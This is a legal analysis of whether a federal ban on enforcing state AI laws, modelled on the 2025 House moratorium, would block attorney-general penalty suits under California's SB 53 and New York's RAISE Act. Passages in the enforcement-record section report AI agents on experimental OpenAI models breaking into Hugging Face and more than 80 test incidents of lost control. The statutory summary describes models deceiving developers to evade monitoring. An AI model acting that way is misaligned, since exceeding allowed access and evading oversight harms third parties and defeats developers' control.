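# Whether a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws would disable attorney-general penalty actions under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

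## The two state laws and the federal moratorium

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. Both laws are enforced mainly through civil penalties, which the state's attorney general must sue to recover. In May 2025, before either was law, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. The Senate removed that provision, the House moratorium, and it never became law. It is still a clear example of an enforcement ban, meaning a federal provision that forbids states to enforce a class of their own laws, whether or not it also forbids them to pass such laws. The effect of an enforcement ban on the penalty suits is hard to determine because a law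 that nobody may enforce may not be equivalent to having no law.

### What the state laws require

The two laws cover the same companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers. The final New York text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds.

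Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

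A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits these risks. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the risks of using its own models internally. Each statute requires the company to follow the framework it writes, but neither specifies how safe a model must be.

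A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to report only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a model, if it contains the required information.

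Both laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California gives the developer 15 days from discovery to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York gives it 72 hours to notify a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

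Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt.

The two laws have minor differences. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, California protects employees who report problems, which New York's act does not, while New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the new office's costs. New York also limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law as well, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise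 Institute, a think tank.

### How the state laws came into force

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of the Governor of California's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact a comprehensive AI policy.

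Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. New York governors and legislative leaders often agree on changes to a bill at signing, and the legislature passes them the following year as a "chapter amendment". Hochul signed the RAISE Act's chapter amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

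The amendment repealed the article of the state code that the December act had created and put a new one in its place, so the December wording no longer describes the law. It replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue threshold for large developers, cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier size, and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, California's law has been in force for eleven months and New York's has not yet taken effect. In preparation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

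### Civil penalties, attorneys general and preemption

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and brings lawsuits in the name of the state or its people. Voters elect the attorney general in both California and New York. The US attorney general is a presidential appointee who heads the federal Justice Department. State and US attorneys general can oppose each other over state AI laws, since President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws.

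A civil penalty is money that a court orders a defendant to pay to the government for breaking a law. Damages, by contrast, compensate the person harmed. The state does not have to prove harm to recover a civil penalty unless the statute makes harm part of the violation. A civil penalty also differs from a criminal fine, which requires a prosecution and a conviction. This difference matters here because the House moratorium exempted state provisions that carry criminal penalties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act enforce the duties described above with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation in either state. A suit by the attorney general to recover a civil penalty is called a penalty action. Private citizens cannot sue for these penalties, even if the attorney general does not.

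Federal constitutional law determines whether Congress can interfere with such a suit. The starting point is the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land and binds state judges to follow them. If a valid federal statute conflicts with a state law, a court applies the federal statute instead of the state law. Lawyers call this preemption.

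Preemption is express when Congress writes it into the statute, for instance by declaring that no state may impose its own labelling rules on a product. A court must then determine from the wording how much state law Congress meant to displace. Preemption can also be implied, when a company could not obey both laws at once, when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals, or when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. The House moratorium would have been an attempt at express preemption, so most of the argument about it concerns its wording. California's legislature allowed for preemption by providing that SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law".

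A policy announcement cannot preempt state law without valid federal law behind it. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has objected to the December 2025 order on this ground, arguing that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order can direct federal officials to sue, and this one also sought to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. Neither step by itself takes away a state attorney general's power to bring a penalty action.

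### The moratorium in Congress, May to July 2025

The moratorium began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, H.R. 1, a large tax and spending package. The package moved under reconciliation, a procedure for budget legislation that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the section containing the moratorium. The section first gives the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, and the moratorium on the states follows in subsection (c).

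The wording changed between committee and the floor. *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that the later version applied to state laws regulating AI systems "entered into interstate commerce" and gained the exception for criminal penalties. The article also calls the measure a ban on "enacting and enforcing" AI regulations, but the operative verb in subsection (c) is "enforce", and the subsection does not prohibit passing laws. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025), published on the day of the vote, described it more accurately as a ban on enforcement. A state legislature could have kept passing AI laws during the ten years, but its attorney general would have had trouble enforcing them.

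The House passed H.R. 1 early on 22 May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025) lists the vote under the previous day because the sitting ran through the night. No Democrat voted for the bill and two Republicans voted against it. Members were voting on the whole package, including taxes and immigration, so the tally is weak evidence of how many wanted the moratorium.

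The Senate vote is better evidence of that, since senators voted on the moratorium alone. On 1 July 2025, during a 27-hour run of votes on amendments, they voted 99 to 1 to remove it, on an amendment from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium's Senate supporters had by then cut it to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband. But the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the result, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, still refers to a ten-year moratorium.

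The Senate passed the rest of the bill the same day, 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and President Trump signed it on 4 July, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. If the bill had kept the House wording, the ten-year moratorium would have run from that signature until July 2035, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have taken effect during it.

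As of early December 2026, no federal statute bars penalty actions under either law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement as the main federal attempts of the past year, "none of them a statute". The leading bill is still pending.

### The questions a ban would raise

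Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the Senate vote, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act almost three months after that. Applying the House moratorium to these two laws is therefore a test of its wording, not a description of current law. Their later dates would not have exempted them, because subsection (c) referred to "any law or regulation" of a state, with no exception for those passed later. The test is useful because Congress has not dropped the idea. Later drafts differ in duration and scope, including one from June 2026 that would preempt some state AI laws for three years, and anyone reading them needs to know how much their effect depends on a verb like "enforce".

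Suppose Congress had enacted the House wording, and in the third year of the ban a large frontier developer lost control of a model, someone died as a result, and the company told no one. SB 53 requires the company to report such an incident within 15 days. Could California's attorney general sue for the penalty during the ban? If not, would the company still have broken California law by failing to report the incident? And could the attorney general claim the penalty once the ten-year ban ended?

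Answering no to the first question leaves the other two open. On one reading, the ban blocks only the lawsuit (*remedy suspended*). The company must still report and breaches state law if it doesn't, but the state cannot sue over the breach while the ban lasts. On the other reading, the ban also lifts the duty to report (*duty suspended*), so a company that stays silent during those years does not violate state law and cannot be penalised for it later. If only the remedy is suspended, the state might be able to sue after the ban ends, provided that the federal statute permits it and the deadline for suing has not passed.

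## How the penalty actions work

The attorneys general of California and New York can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, and for the same four kinds of breach. California's list is in *§ 22757.15* of the California Business and Professions Code (2025). New York's nearly identical list, in *Section 1427* of the New York General Business Law (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

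### The four kinds of breach

The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a required document or send it to the state. These documents include the frontier AI framework, any materially changed version of it, and the transparency report for each new model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Both statutes require the document to be "compliant", so a company that leaves the results of its risk assessments out of a transparency report can be sued just as if it had published nothing.

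The attorney general can also sue a company for making a false or misleading statement of the kind the laws prohibit. Because of the good-faith exemption, the two sides would probably spend much of the case arguing about what the company knew when it made the statement.

A third ground is failing to report a critical safety incident. A company that loses control of a model and reports it on time owes nothing on this ground, even if people died.

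Finally, the attorney general can sue a developer for breaching its own frontier AI framework. Companies write these documents themselves, so conduct that breaches one company's framework could be lawful at another. A company that promises specific tests before every release gives the attorney general more to sue over than one that promises to "consider appropriate testing". A company can change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

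Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act both limit these penalties to "a large frontier developer". If a company with $400 million in revenue concealed a fatal loss of control, it would break the law in either state, but neither attorney general could recover a penalty under these sections. Both legislatures have therefore already imposed some duties without attorney-general penalties. An enforcement ban that suspended only the remedy would put a large developer in a similar position.

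### From breach to judgment

The attorney general first has to find out about the breach. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them on to other state agencies. New York's new office must consider sending them to the attorney general. Neither channel helps much when the breach is a failure to report, although members of the public can also report incidents. In California, employees covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections can also alert the attorney general directly. Outsiders can sometimes spot breaches of a framework by comparing the published framework with the system card for a new model.

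The attorney general can investigate, subpoena documents, and file a complaint in state court. Neither penalty section requires the attorney general to warn the company first or give it time to fix the problem. As in other civil cases, the state would ordinarily have to show that its account is more likely true than not.

New York's section preserves the developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for any harm. That argument would be a weak defense to a charge of failing to publish a document, but it might matter more when the court decides how serious the violation was, since both laws tie the penalty to severity. Neither law lists the factors a court should weigh, so the first judges to hear these cases would have a lot of discretion below the maximum.

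The two penalty sections provide only for a judgment ordering the company to pay. An attorney general who wanted a court to make the company withdraw a model or complete a missing safety test would have to rely on another law.

### New York's administrative penalty

New York can also impose a penalty without a lawsuit. Section 1428 of the General Business Law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts for government inquiries. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material information changes.

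The office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, can impose the penalty without the attorney general after giving the company notice and a hearing. It may charge $1,000 for each day that the company fails to file the statement or correct false information in it. It may also charge an amount equal to any assessments the company owes.

These penalties are "in addition to any other penalty" under the act, so the attorney general might also be able to sue over a missing disclosure statement, which is arguably one of the documents the article requires a developer to transmit. If a court agreed, the company could owe up to $1 million for the same omission on top of the daily charge, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

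### How much a court could award

California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Both states considered much larger maximum penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis, lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, so that fewer companies would face penalties, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. New York's December 2025 act set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and the chapter amendment reduced them to the present figures.

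To see what the current figures mean, suppose that in 2027 a large frontier developer active in both states does the following:

- It releases a model with a transparency report that leaves out the results of its risk assessments.
- It fails to send either state two of the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.
- It skips a test that its framework requires before release.
- It tells the public that it followed the framework, knowing that it did not.

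If the two missing summaries count separately, the company has committed five violations. The maximum penalty would be $5 million in California and $13 million in New York, where the first violation carries up to $1 million and each of the other four up to $3 million. Each law leaves duties under other laws in place, so the company could owe both penalties, up to $18 million in total. If it also went a full year without filing New York's disclosure statement, the daily charge would add $365,000.

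The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and neither law says how to count them. A developer could argue that the skipped test and the false statement about it were one violation, while the state could argue that the company breached its framework again every day it offered the untested model. Severity would still limit the award under either approach, but the maximum penalties would differ greatly.

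| How the court counts | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All five failures as one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Five separate violations | $5 million | $13 million |
| Five separate violations, under the earlier maximums | $50 million | $130 million |
| A framework breach lasting 100 days, counted daily | $100 million | $298 million |

Daily counting looks hard to defend in New York. The legislature wrote a daily penalty into section 1428 but not section 1427, which suggests that the omission was intentional. California's law has no such contrast, but it also has no daily rate. It ties the penalty to the severity of a violation and does not mention duration, though a long breach might count as a more severe one.

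New York's higher maximum depends on what "subsequent" means. It could mean any violation that came after another, which gives the $13 million above. A developer sued over all five at once might argue that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already found an earlier one. All five would then be first violations, and the New York maximum would fall to $5 million.

### The enforcement record

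As of early December 2026, no penalty action under SB 53 is publicly known, and New York cannot bring one under the RAISE Act until the law takes effect. California's attorney general has sued a frontier developer over AI safety, but under older laws.

The earliest prominent allegation came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the framework required extra safeguards at that risk level against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

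OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed this model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

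In a penalty action over this release, a court would have to decide what the framework meant before deciding whether OpenAI had followed it. SB 53 provides no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. If courts accept any reasonable interpretation the company offers of its own framework, breaches will be hard to prove. If they interpret ambiguities against the company, as they often do with the drafter of a contract, companies will have a reason to write more precisely or to promise less.

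The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety and transparency, but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The lack of a public case therefore does not prove that the office rejected the complaint.

The California Attorney General's Office took a more public approach after July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

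California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

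The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53's penalty section. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation it proves. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If 80 of them each counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The state could count violations differently and reach a higher figure. It is also seeking restitution, OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices, none of which SB 53's penalty section provides.

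SB 53 may not have applied to the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor in the state Senate, called this a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the known harm at Hugging Face was to data and computer systems. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments added this kind of limit, restricting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

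That gap affects the duty to report more than it affects the other grounds for a penalty. A company can make a misleading statement or breach its framework without any reportable incident. The November complaint makes similar accusations, but to establish a violation of SB 53, the attorney general would have to connect those accusations to catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly, or to a specific commitment in OpenAI's framework.

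### One plaintiff in each state

Under SB 53, an action to recover the penalty may be "brought only by the Attorney General". This excludes private citizens, as well as the district attorneys and city attorneys who can bring some other civil penalty cases in California. The Midas Project could therefore publish its accusation against OpenAI but could not sue for the penalty. New York's RAISE Act also authorizes the attorney general to sue and rules out a private right of action. Neither law requires the attorney general to sue.

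A company owes an attorney-general penalty only after a court orders it to pay, and the court can do that only after an attorney general sues. Congress could therefore end these penalties under both laws by barring just two officials, the attorneys general of California and New York, from suing. It would not have to repeal or replace the duties the laws impose. A different office enforces New York's administrative penalty, but it is also a state office.

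A law with many possible plaintiffs is harder to disable. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks the court for an order against the companies under the same general law that Bonta used. A federal provision that stopped only Bonta from suing would not stop that case. Under SB 53 itself, the only plaintiffs besides the attorney general are employees, who can sue over retaliation for reporting problems but cannot collect the penalties described here.

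Texas did the opposite with its 2021 abortion law, SB 8, which left enforcement to private lawsuits. Clinics trying to block the law in advance had trouble finding an official to sue. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson*, the US Supreme Court ordered lower courts to dismiss their claims against four of the eight defendants, including the state's attorney general, and let the case proceed only against licensing officials. A developer that believed Congress had barred penalty actions would not have this problem in California or New York. It could raise the federal statute as a defence when the attorney general sued, or ask a federal court to block the suit beforehand.

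A ban on suing would leave the rest of each state's penalty section in place, and the two sections are worded differently. California makes a developer that commits a breach "subject to a civil penalty" in one subsection and lets the attorney general recover that penalty in another. The ban would most directly affect the power to recover. New York's section does not separately state that the developer is liable. It begins with the attorney general's power to sue and lists the breaches that allow the attorney general to use it.

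## Whether the words of the House moratorium cover penalty suits

The wording of the House moratorium leaves little doubt that it would have stopped penalty actions under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It is much less clear about other steps a state might take against a developer, such as serving a subpoena or suing under a general consumer-protection law for conduct that SB 53 also forbids.

### The text the House passed

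The House changed the committee's draft of the moratorium before voting on it, but many descriptions quote the draft. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), a law-journal article on the rejected provision, quotes it, and *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee memo opposing the moratorium, reprints it.

The version that passed is in US Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. For ten years after enactment, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" any of its own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Besides adding the words about interstate commerce and the exception for criminal penalties, the House made three changes to the committee draft:

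- It replaced "regulating" with the longer phrase.
- It moved the ten-year period next to the word "enforce".
- It merged two conditions for an exception. The draft required a law both to remove obstacles to AI and to streamline procedures for adopting it, while the passed text required only one or the other.

The draft put the ten-year period at the end of the sentence, where it could have described either the enforcing or the regulating. In the passed text it plainly describes the enforcing, so whether the ban applies depends on when the state acts. If California sued in the third year of the ban over a report that a company should have filed before the ban began, the ban would block that suit just as it would one over a new breach.

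### Why a penalty action counts as enforcement

The bill defines "artificial intelligence" and the three kinds of technology it covers, but it does not define "enforce". In ordinary usage, a state enforces a law when it makes people obey it or penalizes them for disobeying. A penalty action does the second, and it is hard to think of a meaning of "enforce" that would exclude it.

Section 44101 of the same bill suggests that "enforce" has a limited meaning. Under that section, the federal health secretary may not "implement, administer, or enforce" a Medicare rule until 2035. The moratorium uses only "enforce." California could therefore argue that its Office of Emergency Services may keep receiving incident reports, since that is administration. The contrast doesn't help an attorney general who wants to sue for a penalty, because suing is enforcement even in the narrowest sense.

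People on both sides of the debate expected the moratorium to cover laws like these. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists laws that states could no longer enforce, including an Arizona law that punishes undisclosed election deepfakes with a civil penalty. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, gave the RAISE Act, then a bill, as an example of state legislation they thought would fragment the national market.

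A state attorney general could still argue that the two laws do not regulate "artificial intelligence models" because both place their duties on developers. A court might reject this argument, since almost any AI law places its duties on a person or company, and the ban would cover very little if such laws fell outside it.

The state has a narrower argument based on the phrase "entered into interstate commerce". A model that a company has used only internally may not fit that phrase, yet both states require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use. An attorney general could try to sue over a missing summary for an unreleased model. The developer would reply that the phrase describes the kind of technology a law regulates, and that SB 53 regulates models that companies sell across the country. Even if the state won this point, it could not use the argument to sue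 over a released model.

*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) examines nearly the same "may enforce" wording in the Senate's version and concludes that a company could raise such a ban as a defence.

### Why the rule of construction does not save the two laws

The rule of construction is the paragraph that lists which state laws could still be enforced. Apart from provisions with criminal penalties, it protects a law that meets these conditions:

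- The law's primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy or operate it, or to streamline procedures such as permitting so that people can adopt it more easily.
- The law imposes no substantive "design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fee, or other requirement" on AI. A requirement does not count against the law if it comes from federal law, or if a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions.
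- The law imposes no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

The word "and" joins the conditions, so a law has to meet all of them. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists them the same way in its summary, *U.S. House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement of state AI*.

SB 53 fails the condition about purpose. California's legislature wrote in the act that it intended "to create more transparency", and most of the act tells developers what to publish or report. The act's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, might count as helping AI, but one helpful section would not change the primary purpose of the whole law, and AGORA's copy of the act shows that this section takes effect only if the legislature funds it. New York's legislature stated the same intent in New York State Senate's *An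 Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, and New York's law does not include a computing cluster.

Both laws also fail the condition about requirements. Frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports are documents, so both laws impose documentation requirements. Those requirements apply only to companies that train frontier models, so they do not come from a generally applicable law.

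The exemption for federal requirements might protect one state duty, incident reporting. Each state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for its own. If a developer chose the federal rule, breaching it would also violate the state act, and the state could argue that the requirement "is imposed under Federal law". That argument would help the state little, because the act would still have a disqualifying purpose and would still require frameworks and transparency reports.

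SB 53 meets the fee condition because it charges no fees. New York's charge for its new office is based on cost, but companies selling comparable non-AI systems don't pay it, so New York's law probably fails this condition as well.

Frazier and Thierer, who support the moratorium, read the exceptions more generously, treating each condition as sufficient on its own to exempt a law. Their list has four items and, like the committee draft, omits the criminal-penalty exception. Taken literally, their reading would exempt every state law that imposes no fee, including SB 53 and nearly every other AI law, so the ban would accomplish almost nothing.

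A more plausible version of the supporters' reading would protect any law that helps AI or treats it like comparable technology. This is closer to what the drafters said they wanted. Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped draft the moratorium, told Privacy Daily that it exempted broad consumer-protection laws (*House Republican*, 2025). SB 53 and the RAISE Act would still be unprotected, because they neither help AI nor treat it like comparable technology.

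The strict reading has better support in the text. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collected comments from eight contributors the day after the House vote. One of them, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that the House had revised much of the moratorium's wording but kept the "and", which he thought might be deliberate. The disagreement has serious consequences for civil rights and privacy laws, which few people would describe as laws for promoting AI, but it makes no difference to penalty actions under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

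### What "civil liability" does in the text

The phrase "civil liability" appears only in the list of requirements that disqualify a law from the exception, so imposing civil liability does not by itself bring a law under the ban. A court would first determine whether a state was enforcing a law that regulates AI, and would consider the exception only if it was.

This order matters because the phrase "civil liability" can be misread in two ways. The ban covers the enforcement of "any law or regulation" that regulates AI, whatever the remedy, so an attorney general could not avoid it by arguing that a civil penalty is not "civil liability". Opponents of the moratorium made the opposite mistake by reading the list in the rule of construction as a prohibition. The Senate Commerce Committee memo argues that the rule of construction makes clear an intention to preempt civil liability claims. The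 list is some evidence of what the drafters intended, but the ban can stop a claim only if the claim falls under the main prohibition.

Lawyers could read "civil liability" in either of two ways:

- It could mean a new ground on which someone can be held responsible in a civil case. A state would impose civil liability if it let people injured by an AI model sue the developer for damages. SB 53's penalty section gives injured people no such claim, so on this reading the penalty would not count.
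- It could mean any money that a civil court can order a defendant to pay for breaking the law, including a civil penalty. The neighbouring words "taxation" and "fee" support this reading, since they also concern payments to the government.

The moratorium would cover both state laws whether or not a civil penalty counts as "civil liability", because both require documentation and neither has the primary purpose of helping AI. The distinction could matter only for a law that promoted AI and contained a civil penalty but no other requirement. Such a law would be very strange, since a penalty has to punish the breach of some duty.

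### The exception for criminal penalties

The House also exempted "any provision of a law or regulation to the extent that" violating it "carries a criminal penalty". Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes any breach a crime, so this exception does not cover either law as it stands.

A state might therefore try to regain enforcement by adding a misdemeanor, a minor crime. The moratorium would have allowed this, and the exception has no cut-off date. It also has no minimum penalty, so a small fine might be enough. California already has a provision of this kind in *Labor Code section 1103*, under which a company that breaks the surrounding chapter commits a misdemeanor and faces a fine of up to $5,000.

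Suppose that California made it a misdemeanor, with the same $5,000 maximum, for a large frontier developer to knowingly conceal a critical safety incident. What the state regained would depend on the words "to the extent":

- On the broadest reading, the state could enforce the whole incident-reporting provision, because some violations of it are crimes. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty even from a company that had missed the deadline through carelessness.
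- A more limited reading would let the state act only against knowing concealment, but by any means available. The attorney general could still bring a penalty action for up to $1 million.
- On the narrowest reading, the state could only prosecute. The company would risk the $5,000 fine, and penalty actions would remain blocked.

The broadest reading makes "to the extent" almost meaningless. The reading that protects any means of enforcement against knowing concealment fits the words best, since the exception protects "the enforcement of" a provision, not just criminal enforcement. But a court might hesitate to adopt it, because the House wanted to free AI companies from most state regulation for ten years, and a state could undo much of that by attaching a token fine to each duty. According to Cantwell's summary, states could still prosecute over deepfakes, but victims could not sue. That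 fits the narrowest reading. However, her examples of blocked remedies come from laws that create civil claims, so they do not settle what happens when one provision carries both criminal and civil penalties.

The amendment would have other limits. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, so a new misdemeanor would cover only later conduct. The state would also have to attach a criminal penalty to each duty it wanted to enforce, since criminalising the concealment of incidents would not revive penalty actions over a skipped safety test. If the narrowest reading prevailed, prosecutors would have to prove each case beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil suit.

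### Other ways for a state to act

The penalty action is only one of the tools a state can use against a developer, and the ban would affect the others to different degrees. The assessments in the table assume that a court treats both state laws as regulating AI models.

| State or private action | Would the ban stop it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty action by the attorney general | Yes | The state asks a court to punish a breach of its AI law |
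| New York's $1,000 daily penalty | Yes | A state office punishes a breach of the AI law |
| State suit for an order to comply with the AI law | Yes | The state asks a court to compel obedience |
| Subpoena about a breach of the AI law alone | Probably | The state compels disclosure to prepare a suit it cannot bring |
| Subpoena about suspected fraud or another general offence | Probably not | The state is investigating under a different law |
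| Demand for a settlement over the AI law | Probably | The demand depends on the threat of a barred suit |
| Billing developers for New York's new office | Unclear | Sending a bill may be administration, but compelling payment is enforcement |
| Receiving reports, publishing lists, writing regulations | Probably not | These steps do not compel or punish anyone |
| Employee's whistleblower suit under SB 53 | Probably not, but disputed | The employee is not a state |
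| State suit under a general law, with the AI law as the breach | Probably | The state wins only by proving a breach of the AI law |
| Private suit in California on the same basis | Disputed | The plaintiff is not a state, but the AI law supplies the breach |
| State suit under a general law for deceiving the public | Probably not | The state does not need the AI law to win |

The moratorium would block New York's administrative penalty just as it would block a lawsuit, because imposing a penalty is enforcement even when a hearing comes first. Its text refers to the state as a whole and does not mention courts, so it would bind the new office in the Department of Financial Services as well as the attorney general.

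The office's power to charge developers for its costs is harder to classify. The office could argue that calculating and sending a bill is administration, which the moratorium does not forbid. But if a developer refused to pay, the office would have to penalise it or go to court, and the ban would stop either step, so the developer could ignore the bill while the ban lasted. The drafters also included fees in the rule of construction, which suggests they thought the ban might cover charging one.

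The office could probably still write regulations, just as the legislature could still pass laws. It could also publish the list of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, as the RAISE Act requires. People could then ask a missing company why it was not listed, without the state having punished the company.

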